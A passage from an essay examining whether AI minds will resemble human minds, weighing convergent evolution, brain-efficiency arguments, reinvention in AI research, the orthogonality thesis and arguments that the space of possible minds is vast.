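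Land doubts that the shared use of Pax6 means animal eyes have a common origin. Corals and a species of blind worm have versions of the gene but no eyes, and in vertebrates it also helps to form the nose and the nervous system. He thinks it more likely that an old, general-purpose gene was repeatedly recruited for building eyes. But all animal eyes also detect light with opsins, which belong to one ancient family of proteins. Lineages that started with both Pax6 and opsins did not evolve eyes entirely independently, even if their lenses evolved separately.

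A made-up example shows how much it matters whether lineages acquired a feature independently. Suppose a lineage that could use the feature acquires it with probability 0.9 if the feature is "universal" and 0.3 if it is "contingent". Four lineages have it, and the animals could look exactly alike whether they acquired it independently or inherited it from a single ancestor. If they acquired it independently, the evidence favours "universal" by (0.9 ÷ 0.3)⁴, or 81 to 1, and someone who began undecided should now be almost 99 per cent confident that the feature is universal. If they inherited it, there was only one trial, so the evidence favours "universal" by 3 to 1, and the same person should be 75 per cent confident.

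Real cases tend to be only partly independent. Birds and mammals evolved their brain circuits separately, but partly from materials inherited from a common ancestor, so together they provide more evidence than one independent trial would and less than two would.

The sum also leaves out failures, the lineages that could have used the feature but never acquired it, because lists of convergences contain only successes. Each failure has probability 0.1 under "universal" and 0.7 under "contingent", so each one favours "contingent" by 7 to 1. Three failures are enough to turn 81 to 1 in favour of "universal" into about 4 to 1 against it. It is often hard to say what counts as a failure, since a limpet, for example, may have no use for a better eye. *Nautilus* is a clearer case because it surely has a use for one.

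### Replaying the tape

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould was the best-known critic of the idea that evolution was bound to produce anything like us. In *Wonderful Life* (1989) he imagined rewinding the tape of life to the Cambrian and letting it run again. He thought that different lineages would survive, largely by luck, and that probably nothing like a human would appear. This is the argument for *contingency*, which means that an outcome depends on particular earlier events that could have gone otherwise.

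Richard Lenski has done something similar to replaying the Cambrian, using bacteria. In 1988 he started twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same strain and fed them a little glucose every day. Their broth also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, or some fifteen years, one population evolved the ability to live on citrate. The other eleven still hadn't evolved this ability tens of thousands of generations later.

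Lenski's team had been freezing samples along the way, so they could replay the population's evolution from different points. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski reported in 2008 that bacteria revived from later generations were more likely to evolve citrate use again than bacteria from earlier ones. They concluded that some mutation present by generation 20,000 had made citrate use easier to evolve. This is contingency in Gould's sense, because a change that happened for other reasons gave this population a route to citrate use that the others didn't have.

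The experiment doesn't clearly support Gould, though. All twelve populations evolved faster growth on glucose and larger cells. Citrate use may also be less of a fluke than its appearance in only one of the twelve suggests. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich selected for it directly and got dozens of citrate-using strains, some within 12 generations. Whether an outcome looks contingent depends a good deal on how strongly the conditions favour it.

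Conway Morris, Gould's main opponent, is an expert on the Cambrian fossils, and Gould's book drew on his work. In *Life's Solution* (2003) he accepts that a replay of evolution would differ in its details, but argues that there are many ways to reach a small number of workable outcomes, so something with our general abilities would evolve sooner or later. In *Eyes to See, Brains to Think* he cites play, song and tool-making in crows as signs that sentience was inevitable, and even suggests that minds may be the same everywhere. Crows are fairly weak evidence of inevitability, because they show that tool-making can evolve outside the apes but not how many lineages with similar opportunities never evolved it.

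Russell Powell, a philosopher of biology, takes a position between the two in *Contingency and Convergence* (2020). He thinks many celebrated convergences are weak evidence against Gould because the lineages share so much of their developmental machinery, and he is sympathetic to Gould's view that the basic body plans of animals could have been quite different. But he argues that minds are an exception, because vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods (the group that includes the octopus) separately evolved image-forming eyes and brains that use them to track objects and act on them. Powell's argument is more persuasive than Conway Morris's because he discounts the cases that share too much ancestry. It also supports a much weaker conclusion, since a bee has a mind in his sense, and a bee's mind is very different from a human's.

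### What our own existence can show

Human-level technology has appeared only once on Earth, as far as anyone knows. This single case is too little evidence to conclude either that evolution tends to produce such intelligence or that its appearance was a fluke.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, explain why the evolution of human intelligence does not show that intelligence tends to evolve. Intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Either way, anyone able to ask the question will find that intelligence evolved at least once in their own past, so this finding favours neither hypothesis. Philosophers call this an *observation selection effect*.

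This reasoning treats each of us as a random draw from the observers who actually exist. Some philosophers add the *self-indication assumption*, which holds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which there are many observers. On that view, our existence overwhelmingly favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this holds almost regardless of the biological evidence, which many people will find hard to accept.

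Without that extra rule, we can learn much more from features outside our own ancestry. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation in bats, which observers could have evolved without. If echolocation evolves either on 1 per cent of planets like ours or on all of them, finding it here favours the second possibility by 100 to 1. For the same reason, the intelligence of crows and octopuses is evidence against the idea that getting from a simple nervous system to flexible learning and tool use is extraordinarily difficult.

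Luck could still have played a part in the evolution of intelligence. All these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and neurons themselves might have been a fluke. The crow's kind of intelligence also might not scale up. Similarly, chess programs beat people at chess, as Shulman and Bostrom note, but no one can turn their methods into general intelligence.

The fact that human intelligence evolved only once also doesn't show that it was a fluke. The first species to develop technology may prevent a second from appearing, by taking over the niche or driving its rivals extinct. Humans have outlasted every other hominin. If this is what usually happens, observers will nearly always find no other species as intelligent as themselves, even where such intelligence evolves easily.

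The timing of our evolution provides a little more evidence. Suppose somebody has an hour to pick several locks by trial and error, and we hear about it only if they open them all. In the successful attempts, the very hard locks all take about the same time on average, however hard each one is, and about as much time is left over at the end. Earth probably has about a billion habitable years left, so any extremely improbable steps in our evolution should lie very roughly a billion years apart. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one such step is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. One such step would still make human-level intelligence very rare, however often evolution produces animals as intelligent as crows.

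## The argument that minds are drawn to one human-like region

Separate animal lineages arrived at similar eyes and, to a lesser extent, similar brains. It takes four premises to get from there to a prediction about AI:

1. A problem with tight constraints has few good solutions.
2. General intelligence is such a problem.
3. The human mind lies in the region where the good solutions are.
4. AI training faces the same problem.

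If all four are true, a training process that gets good enough results will end up with something like a human mind, whatever its builders intended. But some could be true without the others. For example, general intelligence might have one best design, but human minds could be far from it, because humans may simply have been the first species clever enough to build a civilisation.

### Attractors and basins

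A marble released on hilly ground rolls to the bottom of whichever valley it starts in. The bottom is an attractor, and the slopes leading down to it are its basin. The bottom is also stable, because a marble nudged a little way up the slope rolls back.

Gradient descent provides an exact example. Suppose a network has just one weight, w, and its loss is (w² − 1)². The loss is zero at w = 1 and w = −1, and positive everywhere else. If training takes small enough steps, these two values are attractors. A network that starts with a positive weight will end at 1, and one that starts with a negative weight will end at −1.

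According to the convergence argument, the landscape of possible minds has one broad valley with human minds at the bottom, or, if there are other valleys, nearly every realistic starting point still leads to the human one. Eyes are a reason for caution, because they have two common designs even though optics tightly constrains them.

Where the valleys lie also depends on what the process minimises. If engineers change the loss to (w − 3)², a network at w = 1 will move to w = 3. So anyone who argues that human minds are stable also has to say which pressures keep them stable, and whether the same pressures act on a machine.

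### One mentality and one learning machine

Conway Morris suggests that evolved minds may be "not only universal, but also the same". He argues that the senses converge, from smell to echolocation, and sees hints that different animals' ways of perceiving are fundamentally equivalent. He suggests that deeper in the nervous system there may be only one mentality.

The evidence he mentions is mostly about perception, where the claim is easiest to believe. A bat and a dolphin both have to work out where an echo came from, and sound obeys the same laws for both. Similarity in how they do this is weak evidence that their minds are the same overall. If a crow and a human have the same "mentality", then the term doesn't cover most of what we would want to know about an AI system, such as whether it can do mathematics or would keep a promise.

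Jacob Cannell's argument is about machines. In outline:

1. The brain is a universal learning machine, with one general procedure that learns vision, language and nearly everything else.
2. It is close to the limit of what any learning machine could do on ten watts.
3. So any practical general AI will be roughly brain-like, and people could raise it safely much as they raise children.

Experiments on ferrets are some of the best evidence that the brain learns in this general way. In 2000 Sharma and colleagues reported redirecting nerve fibres from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That region developed cells tuned to edges at particular angles, as visual cortex does, and the animals could use it to see, though not as well as normal ferrets. Critics reply that brain regions specialise in much the same places in nearly everyone, and that people who lose the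 region for recognising faces often never fully recover that ability. Cannell attributes the common layout largely to wiring, since the region nearest the input from the eyes learns to see.

If Cannell is right about this, it is harder to see why a machine of the same kind should have a human mind, since a piece of cortex can learn either to hear or to see, depending on its input. Cannell accepts this, and says that the same learner in a dolphin's body would come to rely on echolocation. He expects AI to be human-like because it will learn from human experience and culture, which is the training-data version of the only-model argument. His case for convergence covers only the learning algorithm, and he relies on human data for the rest of the resemblance.

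### Counting switches

Cannell argued that the brain is near the limit by comparing it with a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip used to train neural networks. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the junctions between neurons. If each one passes a signal about once a second, the brain performs about 10¹⁴ switching events a second. Cannell put a GPU of the time at perhaps 10¹⁸, or 10,000 times as many, yet no program running on it came close to human intelligence. He concluded that the brain gets nearly as much intelligence out of each switching event as anything could.

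One problem with this comparison is that a synapse does more than a transistor. In his essay *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimates that the most precise synapses do the equivalent of multiplying two 8-bit numbers, and that doing this with an analogue signal takes about 100,000 charge carriers, each acting as a tiny switch. If every synapse were that precise, the brain's total would be 10¹⁹, more than the chip's. Most are less precise, so the real figure is lower, but the gap of 10,000 depends on what one counts. Cannell also estimates that the brain and a GPU have roughly similar computing throughput, but that the brain uses about 10 watts and the GPU about 300.

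The comparison would not establish a limit even if the count were right. A chip switches about as often when running a bad program as a good one, so the figures show that people had not yet written very good programs for GPUs. The brain could still be anywhere from nearly perfect to mediocre.

Cannell also argues from physics. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature must release at least about 0.02 electronvolts of heat, a minimum called the Landauer limit. He argues that erasing a bit reliably takes closer to 1 electronvolt, and that brains and chips both spend much of their energy sending signals along wires. By his estimate, the brain is within about a factor of ten of the physical limit for its size.

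*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, disputes nearly every step. It argues that a computer could in principle recover most of the energy that represents a bit and would have to lose only 0.02 electronvolts. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally would then need less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 in Cannell's analogue estimate. Moving information requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any. Cannell answered that he meant only conventional computers, the kind people know how to build, and that machines able to recover the energy may never be practical. He agreed that he should state this qualification more consistently. His claim is therefore about engineering limits, which future engineers may find ways around.

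The outcome of this dispute hardly matters, though, to the question of what AI minds will be like. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AI safety*, Steven Byrnes takes no position on whether the brain is near the limits and asks why a wildly different algorithm couldn't get just as near. I see no answer to this in the physics, which concerns the energy a switch or wire uses, not what the computation is for. A spreadsheet and a chess program can run on the same chip at the same efficiency. Cannell says in his essay that he does not directly address how good the brain's learned software is, and elsewhere he calls his argument about software "softer and less quantitative".

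The essay does contain an argument about the brain's circuits. People can recognise what is in a picture in a tenth of a second to a second. Each step from one group of neurons to the next takes about a hundredth of a second, so recognition takes between a dozen and a hundred steps. Cannell thinks this is close to the minimum, and infers that the fastest possible minds will be brain-like. But two procedures can have the same number of steps and do different things at each one. And a chip that runs a billion cycles a second completes 100 million in a tenth of a second, so keeping the number of steps low matters much less for a chip than for a brain.

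### Giant universe or unique solution

Byrnes describes two schools of thought about AI algorithms. The "Giant Universe" school, which he associates with Eliezer Yudkowsky, holds that the universe of possible algorithms for general intelligence is vast and that every human mind that has ever existed lies within one tiny speck of it. The "Unique Solution" school, which he associates with Cannell, treats learning, planning, reasoning and inventing as parts of a single problem, which may have just one natural, practical solution. If it does, future AI algorithms should resemble the brain's.

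Much of the disagreement arises because one school counts all possible algorithms and the other counts only practical ones. There are certainly many possible ways to get general intelligence that nobody could use, such as rerunning the whole of animal evolution on a computer, so there could be a huge number of possible algorithms but only one practical one. Byrnes leans toward "Unique Solution" only for learning algorithms, and toward "Giant Universe" for trained models and their desires.

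His reasons for thinking that the algorithm might be unique are mostly cases of reinvention, which show that some problems lead different people to the same answer. One is the fast Fourier transform, a way of breaking a signal into its component frequencies. For n measurements, the direct method needs about n² multiplications and the fast one about n log₂ n, so a million measurements take roughly 20 million multiplications instead of a trillion. Carl Friedrich Gauss worked out a version in about 1805 but never published it, and James Cooley and John Tukey reinvented the method in 1965.

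For brains, Byrnes's examples are temporal-difference learning, self-supervised learning (in which a system learns by predicting its own input) and feedback control. AI researchers arguably came up with all three before anyone found them in the brain. Temporal-difference learning corrects each prediction using the next one. In the 1990s neuroscientists noticed that the firing of dopamine neurons seemed to track the size of such corrections. These neurons fire when a monkey gets juice it didn't expect. Once the monkey has learned that a light comes before the juice, they fire in response to the light instead.

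This match is striking but only partly independent. The researchers who developed the method did not copy dopamine neurons, because nobody understood the neurons' role at the time, but they did draw on conditioning experiments, which study behaviour that those neurons help to produce. Deep learning also borrowed from neuroscience, so its similarity to the brain is only partly independent too. Byrnes still counts its success over less brain-like methods as some evidence for "Unique Solution". That seems right, because copying explains why researchers tried brain-like networks but not why the networks worked so well. The evidence isn't strong, though, since researchers have tried only a few of the alternatives.

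Byrnes is more confident than these cases justify. He expects researchers on broadly brain-like paths to succeed, and everyone else to fail or drift toward brain-like methods. He declines to give his full reasons in public because they might help someone build a dangerous system. This may be responsible, but it leaves others with little except the examples for judging his view.

### Fourteen reinvented traits

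In the April preprint *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, Spiro (2026) tried to count reinventions systematically. He lists 14 features of AI architectures that were each invented three to five times by different research groups working on different applications. Attention, normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range) and gating (in which one signal controls whether another gets through) were each invented five times. Each still has four inventions when he counts only those with different applications and no shared authors. He explains the pattern by a landscape with "a finite number of high-fitness basins", which is the first premise of the convergence argument in the language of evolutionary biology.

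Laboratories read each other's papers, which weakens the comparison with convergent evolution. An engineer who works on images can read about attention in a translation system, whereas bats could not learn flight from birds. Spiro concedes this and says that his counts are upper bounds. But he understates the problem, because he also says that AI architectures inherit components from their predecessors through citation and code reuse. If that counts as inheritance, two groups that have read the same papers have a common ancestor, even if they have no author in common.

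Whether the inventions were independent makes a large difference to the strength of the evidence. With the made-up probabilities from the discussion of animals, four independent inventions favour a universal solution by 81 to 1. One invention that three other groups read about and adopted favours it by only 3 to 1. The evidence from attention is probably somewhere in between, since the later groups still had to find that it worked for their problem. But the spread of attention from translation to images shows that it is useful for both, not that researchers would have found it anyway.

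Another of Spiro's figures may reflect the same problem. He divides the number of inventions by the number of lineages, using about 20 major research groups for AI and millions of species for biology, and finds that convergence is about 50,000 times more intense in AI. He takes this as a measure of how much faster deliberate search is than natural selection. But the figure would also be high if the research groups talked to each other. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to check what each group had read about each of the 14 traits.

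Most of the preprint examines what happens when researchers remove a part from a working system. In 568 such experiments, removal made performance worse in 68 per cent of cases, made little difference in 19 per cent and improved it in 13 per cent. Spiro finds that this pattern resembles the effects of mutations in viruses, yeast and fruit flies, although he had to reconstruct most of the biological data from published summaries. He accepts that any machine built from separate parts might show a similar pattern. The resemblance also does not show that AI systems are like organisms, because two searches can have similar statistics and find very different things.

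### Whether hard problems have few solutions

Mathematics provides better support for the first premise. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, start from an idea Yamins developed earlier with the philosopher Rosa Cao: the harder a task is, the fewer networks of a given size can do it, and the more alike any two of those networks will be. They turn this into theorems about pairs of networks with similar layers.

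The theorems use two standards of likeness. Two layers are *weakly aligned* if stretching, rotating and shifting the activity in one gives the activity in the other. They are *strongly aligned* if their individual units match one to one, apart from a change of scale. A common type of unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If two networks are weakly aligned both before and after such units, every unit that the task uses must have a matching unit in the other network, because each unit's response has a kink at zero that stretching and rotating can't remove.

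How many units this covers depends on the task. If a layer has d units and the task needs at least m of them, at least a fraction m/d of the units must match. In a layer of 1,000 units, that means at least 90 per cent for a hard task that needs 900 units, but only 5 per cent for an easy one that needs 50.

A second group of theorems shows that if two networks agree at their last layer, and neither has redundant units, their earlier layers must match too, except for a vanishingly rare set of weights. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks. They leave open whether real networks and brains are minimal in this sense, and whether training might favour the rare exceptions.

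This is a serious argument for convergence, and it covers more than the reinvention cases do. But the theorem's conclusion about the other layers holds only if the two networks agree at the last layer, and systems with different goals will often give different outputs in the same situation. The theorem supports the idea that systems doing the same hard task will represent things alike, but it gives no reason to think they will take on the same task.

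### Whether general intelligence is one problem

General intelligence has no exact definition, unlike the Fourier transform, where everyone looking for a fast algorithm is solving the same problem. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) defines intelligence as reaching a fixed goal by variable means, a definition it attributes to the psychologist William James. In one of its examples, newts can form the same kidney tubule by very different mechanisms. Normally, 8 to 10 cells join to form the tubule's wall, but when experimenters make the cells enormous, a single cell bends around itself and leaves the right hole in the middle.

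Pezzulo and Levin think that evolution found a general recipe for intelligence, with principles such as building a system from parts that can each solve problems of their own. But they see this recipe in cells and flatworms as well as in people. If there is one region of good solutions and it includes a newt's kidney, a system can be in that region without being human-like.

One could define general intelligence more narrowly, as the ability to do what people can do. This is close to what AI companies mean, and it makes the problem much more definite. It also makes the argument partly circular, because testing for things people can do guarantees that human minds are among the good solutions.

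The human brain also evolved under different limits from those of a data centre. It had to run on about ten watts in a body that keeps cool by sweating. *Brain Efficiency* puts the top firing rate of neurons at about 1,000 times a second and the speed of their signals at no more than 100 metres a second, both roughly a million times slower than the equivalents in a computer. Cannell argues that this slowness makes sense with so little power, because it leaves room for an enormous memory. That may well be true, but a design that is excellent at ten watts may be a poor one for a data centre that can use a hundred million.

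Cannell's own comparison of brains with AI systems includes two cases in which the AI systems use a different solution because it is easier on their hardware. Convolutional image networks need to store each filter only once. A brain can't easily do this, because its memory is in its synapses and each part of the visual field needs its own copy. Go programs examine at least ten times as many imagined positions per move as a human player does, which he thinks makes up for learning less from each position.

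Yet brains and artificial networks sometimes develop similar features. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) includes a sceptic's explanation that both process similar images and solve similar recognition tasks, so it is unsurprising that they learn similar things. The paper answers that natural selection and gradient descent are such different processes that some shared constraint must be selecting the solution. I think the sceptic can accept this, because the images and tasks could themselves be the shared constraint. A machine with different inputs and tasks would then not be subject to it.

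The same goes for the pressures that keep human minds as they are. Byrnes mentions the fear of heights, which helps keep people from falling off cliffs. Among primates, a mutation that removed this fear would tend to disappear because its carriers would be more likely to die. An AI system running in a data centre cannot fall off anything, so if it ended up without the fear, no similar pressure would restore it.

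## The argument that the space of possible minds is vast

If nothing in a data centre would keep a mind humanlike, it matters how many other kinds of mind are possible. *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the best-known argument that there are a great many. Byrnes places Yudkowsky in the "Giant Universe" school. When people ask Yudkowsky what AIs will be like, he calls this a trick question because it assumes that AIs form a natural class, a group whose members are alike enough that studying some of them tells you about the others.

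He says humans form such a class because we all have the same brain architecture, and members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ very much. A complex organ needs many genes working together, and if only some people had those genes, their children would keep losing part of the set. "AI" covers a vastly larger range, and he compares the term to a word for everything that isn't a duck. In his view, a pair of AI designs could have less in common than a person and a petunia do.

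He pictures possible minds as a map on which all humans fit into a tiny dot. Around the dot are minds smarter than ours but still recognisably people, then whatever those minds might grow into, and then everything stranger. Bostrom (2012), in *The superintelligent will*, uses a similar picture. He says the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different to us because we measure the distance between them on a human scale.

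Yudkowsky also estimates the size of the space, counting only the minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits (about 125 gigabytes) or fewer. There are roughly 2 to the trillionth power of these specifications, a number with about 300 billion digits. A claim about all such minds has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them has some feature has that many chances to be true. He therefore advises against saying that all minds do something or that no minds do.

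The advice is sound, although the counting makes it seem stronger than it is. Many of the specifications will describe the same mind, or nothing that anyone would call a mind. Some general claims are also true by definition, such as that all these minds would each fit on a 125-gigabyte drive. A loose definition of a mind makes it easier to conclude that the space is vast, and one reader complained that Yudkowsky hadn't said what a mind is. Yudkowsky counts human brains as minds, excludes natural selection and is unsure about AIXI, an idealised agent that would need infinite computing power.

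The advice also applies to people who agree with Yudkowsky, since "No AI will have human feelings" is also a claim about a huge range of minds. Popular versions of the argument infer that other minds are unlikely to share our motives from the fact that human minds occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds. This inference requires a further premise about which minds people will build.

### Sloman's structured space

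The phrase "space of possible minds" is older than Yudkowsky's essay. Shanahan credits it to the philosopher Aaron Sloman, whose paper "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" was published in 1984. Ball (2022) quotes the paper at length in *The Book of Minds*. Sloman started with familiar differences, such as those between infants and adults, between chimpanzees and mice, and between identical computers running different programs. He wanted to abandon the idea of a single boundary between things with minds and things without, and expected to find many boundaries and "not two but many extremes" in a space that runs from thermostats through bacteria to people.

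Sloman was more interested in the structure of the space than in its size. He wanted researchers to work out what each sort of mind can do and what enables it to do so. In *Can we design a mind* (2002), he argues that the space of designs has an intelligible structure, and rejects the view that evolved minds are just a tangle of mechanisms that happen to work. In *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, he adds that researchers need to study niches, the sets of requirements that different minds meet. Even if all of this is right, the designs that meet a particular set of requirements may be few and rather similar.

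In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) treats all minds as software and argues there are infinitely many of them. If so, it is unclear what it means to call human minds a tiny fraction of the total. Half of the whole numbers are even when they are listed as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, but only a third are even when they are listed as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one. Both lists contain every whole number, so the size of a fraction of an infinite set depends on how one weights its members. To forecast what AI will be like, we need to weight each kind of mind by the probability that developers will produce it.

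### Predicting other minds by consulting our own

Yudkowsky also has an explanation for why people expect AI to be human-like. To predict what someone else will do, we imagine what we would do in their place. This works fairly well for other people because their brains are like ours. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a page on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, he and Nate Soares give the example of old pulp magazine covers showing bug-eyed aliens carrying off beautiful women. They guess that the illustrators had no theory of how giant insects could have evolved to desire women, but found the women attractive themselves and so didn't think it odd that an alien would too.

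Yudkowsky and Soares think a similar mistake leads people to underrate machines. In 1989 Garry Kasparov said that no computer would ever beat him. In February 1996 an early version of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat him the next year, sacrificed a pawn against him, and he called it "a wonderful and extremely human move". The program had found the move by search, using a fairly crude method of scoring positions. Kasparov seems to have assumed that a computer without human insight would play like a person who lacked it. Deep Blue did a human task by very different means, although it could do only that task and engineers had written its search by hand.

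The explanation of the intuition is a *debunking argument*: it explains a belief without assuming that the belief is true. If we judge other minds by our own, we will expect AI to be human-like whether or not it will be. Suppose that 90 per cent of people would have this intuition in either case. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9 ÷ 0.9, or 1, so the intuition is not evidence either way.

The argument that the space of possible minds is vast isn't evidence that AI will be alien. Someone might expect AI to be human-like because it learns from human writing, or because hard problems have few solutions, and neither reason involves imagining oneself as a computer. Yudkowsky and Soares say only that it is invalid to assume human-like emotions "without further argument". They also reject the opposite assumption, common in films, that an AI must be cold and literal-minded because it is a machine.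 They predict that a superhuman AI would probably be indifferent to humanity, but that prediction needs separate evidence about how training works.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is a more precise claim about goals, that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal (roughly, motive). By intelligence he means something like skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve one's ends.

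The thesis includes the words "more or less" because it has exceptions. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on his work, explains that a complex goal might require a fairly complex mind. A thermostat, for instance, can't pursue justice. The commentary also emphasizes the words "could be" in Bostrom's supposition that a superintelligent AI could be programmed with unchanging final goals that override everything else.

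Some philosophers doubt that a highly intelligent being could have just any goal. Derek Parfit imagined a hedonist who cares about how he will feel on every day except future Tuesdays, and would therefore choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Wednesday. This preference seems irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at planning his week around it, and the thesis is only about this kind of intelligence.

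In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with almost any goal can exist. One of his examples is AIXI, which chooses the actions it calculates will bring the most reward. Its designer could reward anything, so its skill doesn't limit what its goal can be. Nobody could build AIXI, so Armstrong also argues that agents of this kind could physically exist.

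Even if the thesis is true, we cannot infer from it which combinations of intelligence and goals are likely. A loaded die can land on any face and still land on six 99 times in 100. Bostrom says in a note that the thesis concerns what is logically possible and does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligent agent a particular goal.

The thesis is a good answer to the claim that any sufficiently intelligent system must come to care about people, but not to the claim that systems trained on human writing usually will. It also doesn't address concepts or reasoning, so an AI with a very strange final goal might still understand the world much as we do.

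### From "vast" to "unlike us"

Training moves toward lower loss, and engineers mostly start from designs that already work, so AI development does not sample possible minds at random. We can therefore infer little from the size of the space about which minds will result unless we also know how strongly this process favours some designs over others.

Suppose that one possible design in a million is human-like, and that training is w times as likely to produce any given human-like design as any given alien one. For every human-like design there are 999,999 others, so the chance that a trained system is human-like is w ÷ (w + 999,999). If w is 1, the chance is one in a million. If w is a million, it is about half, and if w is 100 million, it is about 99 per cent.

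Training routinely produces biases much larger than a millionfold. Almost every possible setting of a language model's weights would produce gibberish, yet training reliably finds settings that produce fluent English. The rarity of human-like minds among possible minds therefore does not by itself show that training won't find them.

People who expect alien minds can fairly reply that a bias toward human-like designs needs its own explanation. Training favours fluency over gibberish because fluency lowers the loss. But if an alien design predicts text just as well as a human-like one, the loss doesn't favour the human-like design. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly say that a machine can be highly intelligent without the neural circuitry behind human vengefulness or fairness. Suppose training is a trillion times likelier to find any given competent design than any given incompetent one. If one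 competent design in a million is human-like, and training is equally likely to find each competent design, a competent system still has only a one-in-a-million chance of being human-like.

But the claim that training treats all competent designs equally is also an assumption, and it needs as much evidence as the assumption that training favours human-like designs. The two arguments for resemblance would change different parts of the calculation. If AI learns from human data, as in the best version of the only-model argument, training may favour human-like designs, which would raise w. If the convergence argument is right, few competent designs are alien, so "one in a million" is the wrong number. w could also be much higher for concepts than for motives.

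One of Yudkowsky's readers argued that the first general AIs would be close to human minds because a mind comes mostly from culture. If wolves raised a clone of Einstein, the reader wrote, the result would be a sort of smart wolf mind in a human body. Another reader answered that a wolf raised by Einsteins would not become another Einstein, because it doesn't have the brain for it. Both are probably right. An AI could learn from human culture and still lack whatever enables a child to become a person by learning from it, although language models have clearly learned more from human books than a wolf could.

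Yudkowsky's point about natural classes also looks weaker now than it did in 2008. He counts humans as a natural class because we share a brain architecture. Most of today's language models also share an architecture and are trained on much the same text, so by his test generalising about them is fairly reasonable. But they could all be similar to each other and still be very different from us.

### Lego bricks and petunias

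Yudkowsky supports his comparison with the petunia by citing ATP synthase, a rotating molecular machine that is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria. When many genes depend on another gene, a mutation in that gene tends to cause problems for all of them, so the gene changes little as species evolve. Two AI designs might not share anything like the machinery that humans and petunias have in common.

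In a comment on the essay, Phil Goetz agreed that the space of possible minds is very large but thought that this argument for it was invalid. He wrote that all life uses roughly the same set of Lego bricks, and that Lego is very versatile. He offered a parallel argument that he considered obviously wrong: because all English documents contain the word "the", two works of literature from different countries might be less similar than *Hamlet* is to a restaurant menu. Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky was talking about how evolution gets stuck with old parts, whereas AI designers don't have to keep them. That difference is real, but it doesn't address Goetz's objection that shared parts are a poor measure of similarity.

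If Goetz is right, there is even more room for variety than Yudkowsky's argument suggests, since the same components can make a petunia or a person. But it is also harder to infer from differences in an AI's parts that the AI will be unlike us. A Russian novel and an English one can tell similar stories without a word in common, and crows and apes have similar abilities despite differences in their neurons. The objection equally weakens the argument that AI will resemble us because engineers borrowed ideas from brains. An image network and a visual cortex may both use small filters, but that similarity could be as trivial as two documents both using the word "the".

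### If AI does or does not share the sources of human ability

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about AI alignment, thinks there is trouble whether AI is human-like or not. In January 2023 he posed what he calls an anthropomorphic AI dilemma about AI that can do almost any task at least as well as a person who is competent at it. Such a system will either work internally as humans do or it won't, though he accepts that there are many possibilities in between. By working as humans do, he means sharing most of the sources of human ability, rather than traits like getting angry or being slow at arithmetic. He calls these sources "dark matter" because we mostly don't understand them explicitly.

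If AI does share them, he expects that developers could make it far more capable very quickly, because they can enlarge and copy a program in ways they can't with a brain. One of his reasons is that ideas combine: a hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs and two hundred make 19,900, so doubling the number of ideas a mind can hold might more than double what it can do with them. Developers could also copy one mathematician's most productive habits of thought into ten thousand minds, and a system that doesn't age could learn from projects longer than a human lifetime.

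The argument about combining ideas is suggestive, but most pairs of ideas are useless, and large committees tend not to be brilliant. Copying seems a stronger reason, because people need years to pass on a way of thinking and often fail.

Benson-Tilsen expects AI to be hard to understand, and therefore hard to align, if it does not share the sources of human ability. People understand one another largely by finding a matching thought in their own minds. A coffee cup means much the same to you as it does to me, so what you do with one makes sense to me. This is close to the habit that Yudkowsky and Soares warn against, and Benson-Tilsen worries that we have little to replace it with. We could look for patterns in how an alien system behaves, but he thinks such patterns tend to fail when the system starts using its abilities in new kinds of situations.

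Deep Blue shows that a system can be unlike us without being mysterious. But its programmers wrote it themselves, while researchers would have to work out a trained network's methods by examining its internals. Benson-Tilsen accepts that some constraints, such as those of law, negotiation or mathematical proof, might make even an alien system's behaviour more predictable, and that somebody might find a way to align a system they don't understand.

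Sharing the sources of human ability also would not guarantee shared motives. If Byrnes is right about the effect of different rewards, an AI in the first half of the dilemma could think much as we do and improve very fast, but have different motives from ours.

Benson-Tilsen also warns that human assumptions can be hard to spot. Most people who think about AI know better than to assume it will feel fear, but they might still assume it will make plans as people do, by choosing a promising outline and filling in the details. He thinks abstract features like this are more likely than fear to appear in an alien mind, but less likely than they seem to someone who has only known human minds.

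## The view that convergence depends on shared conditions

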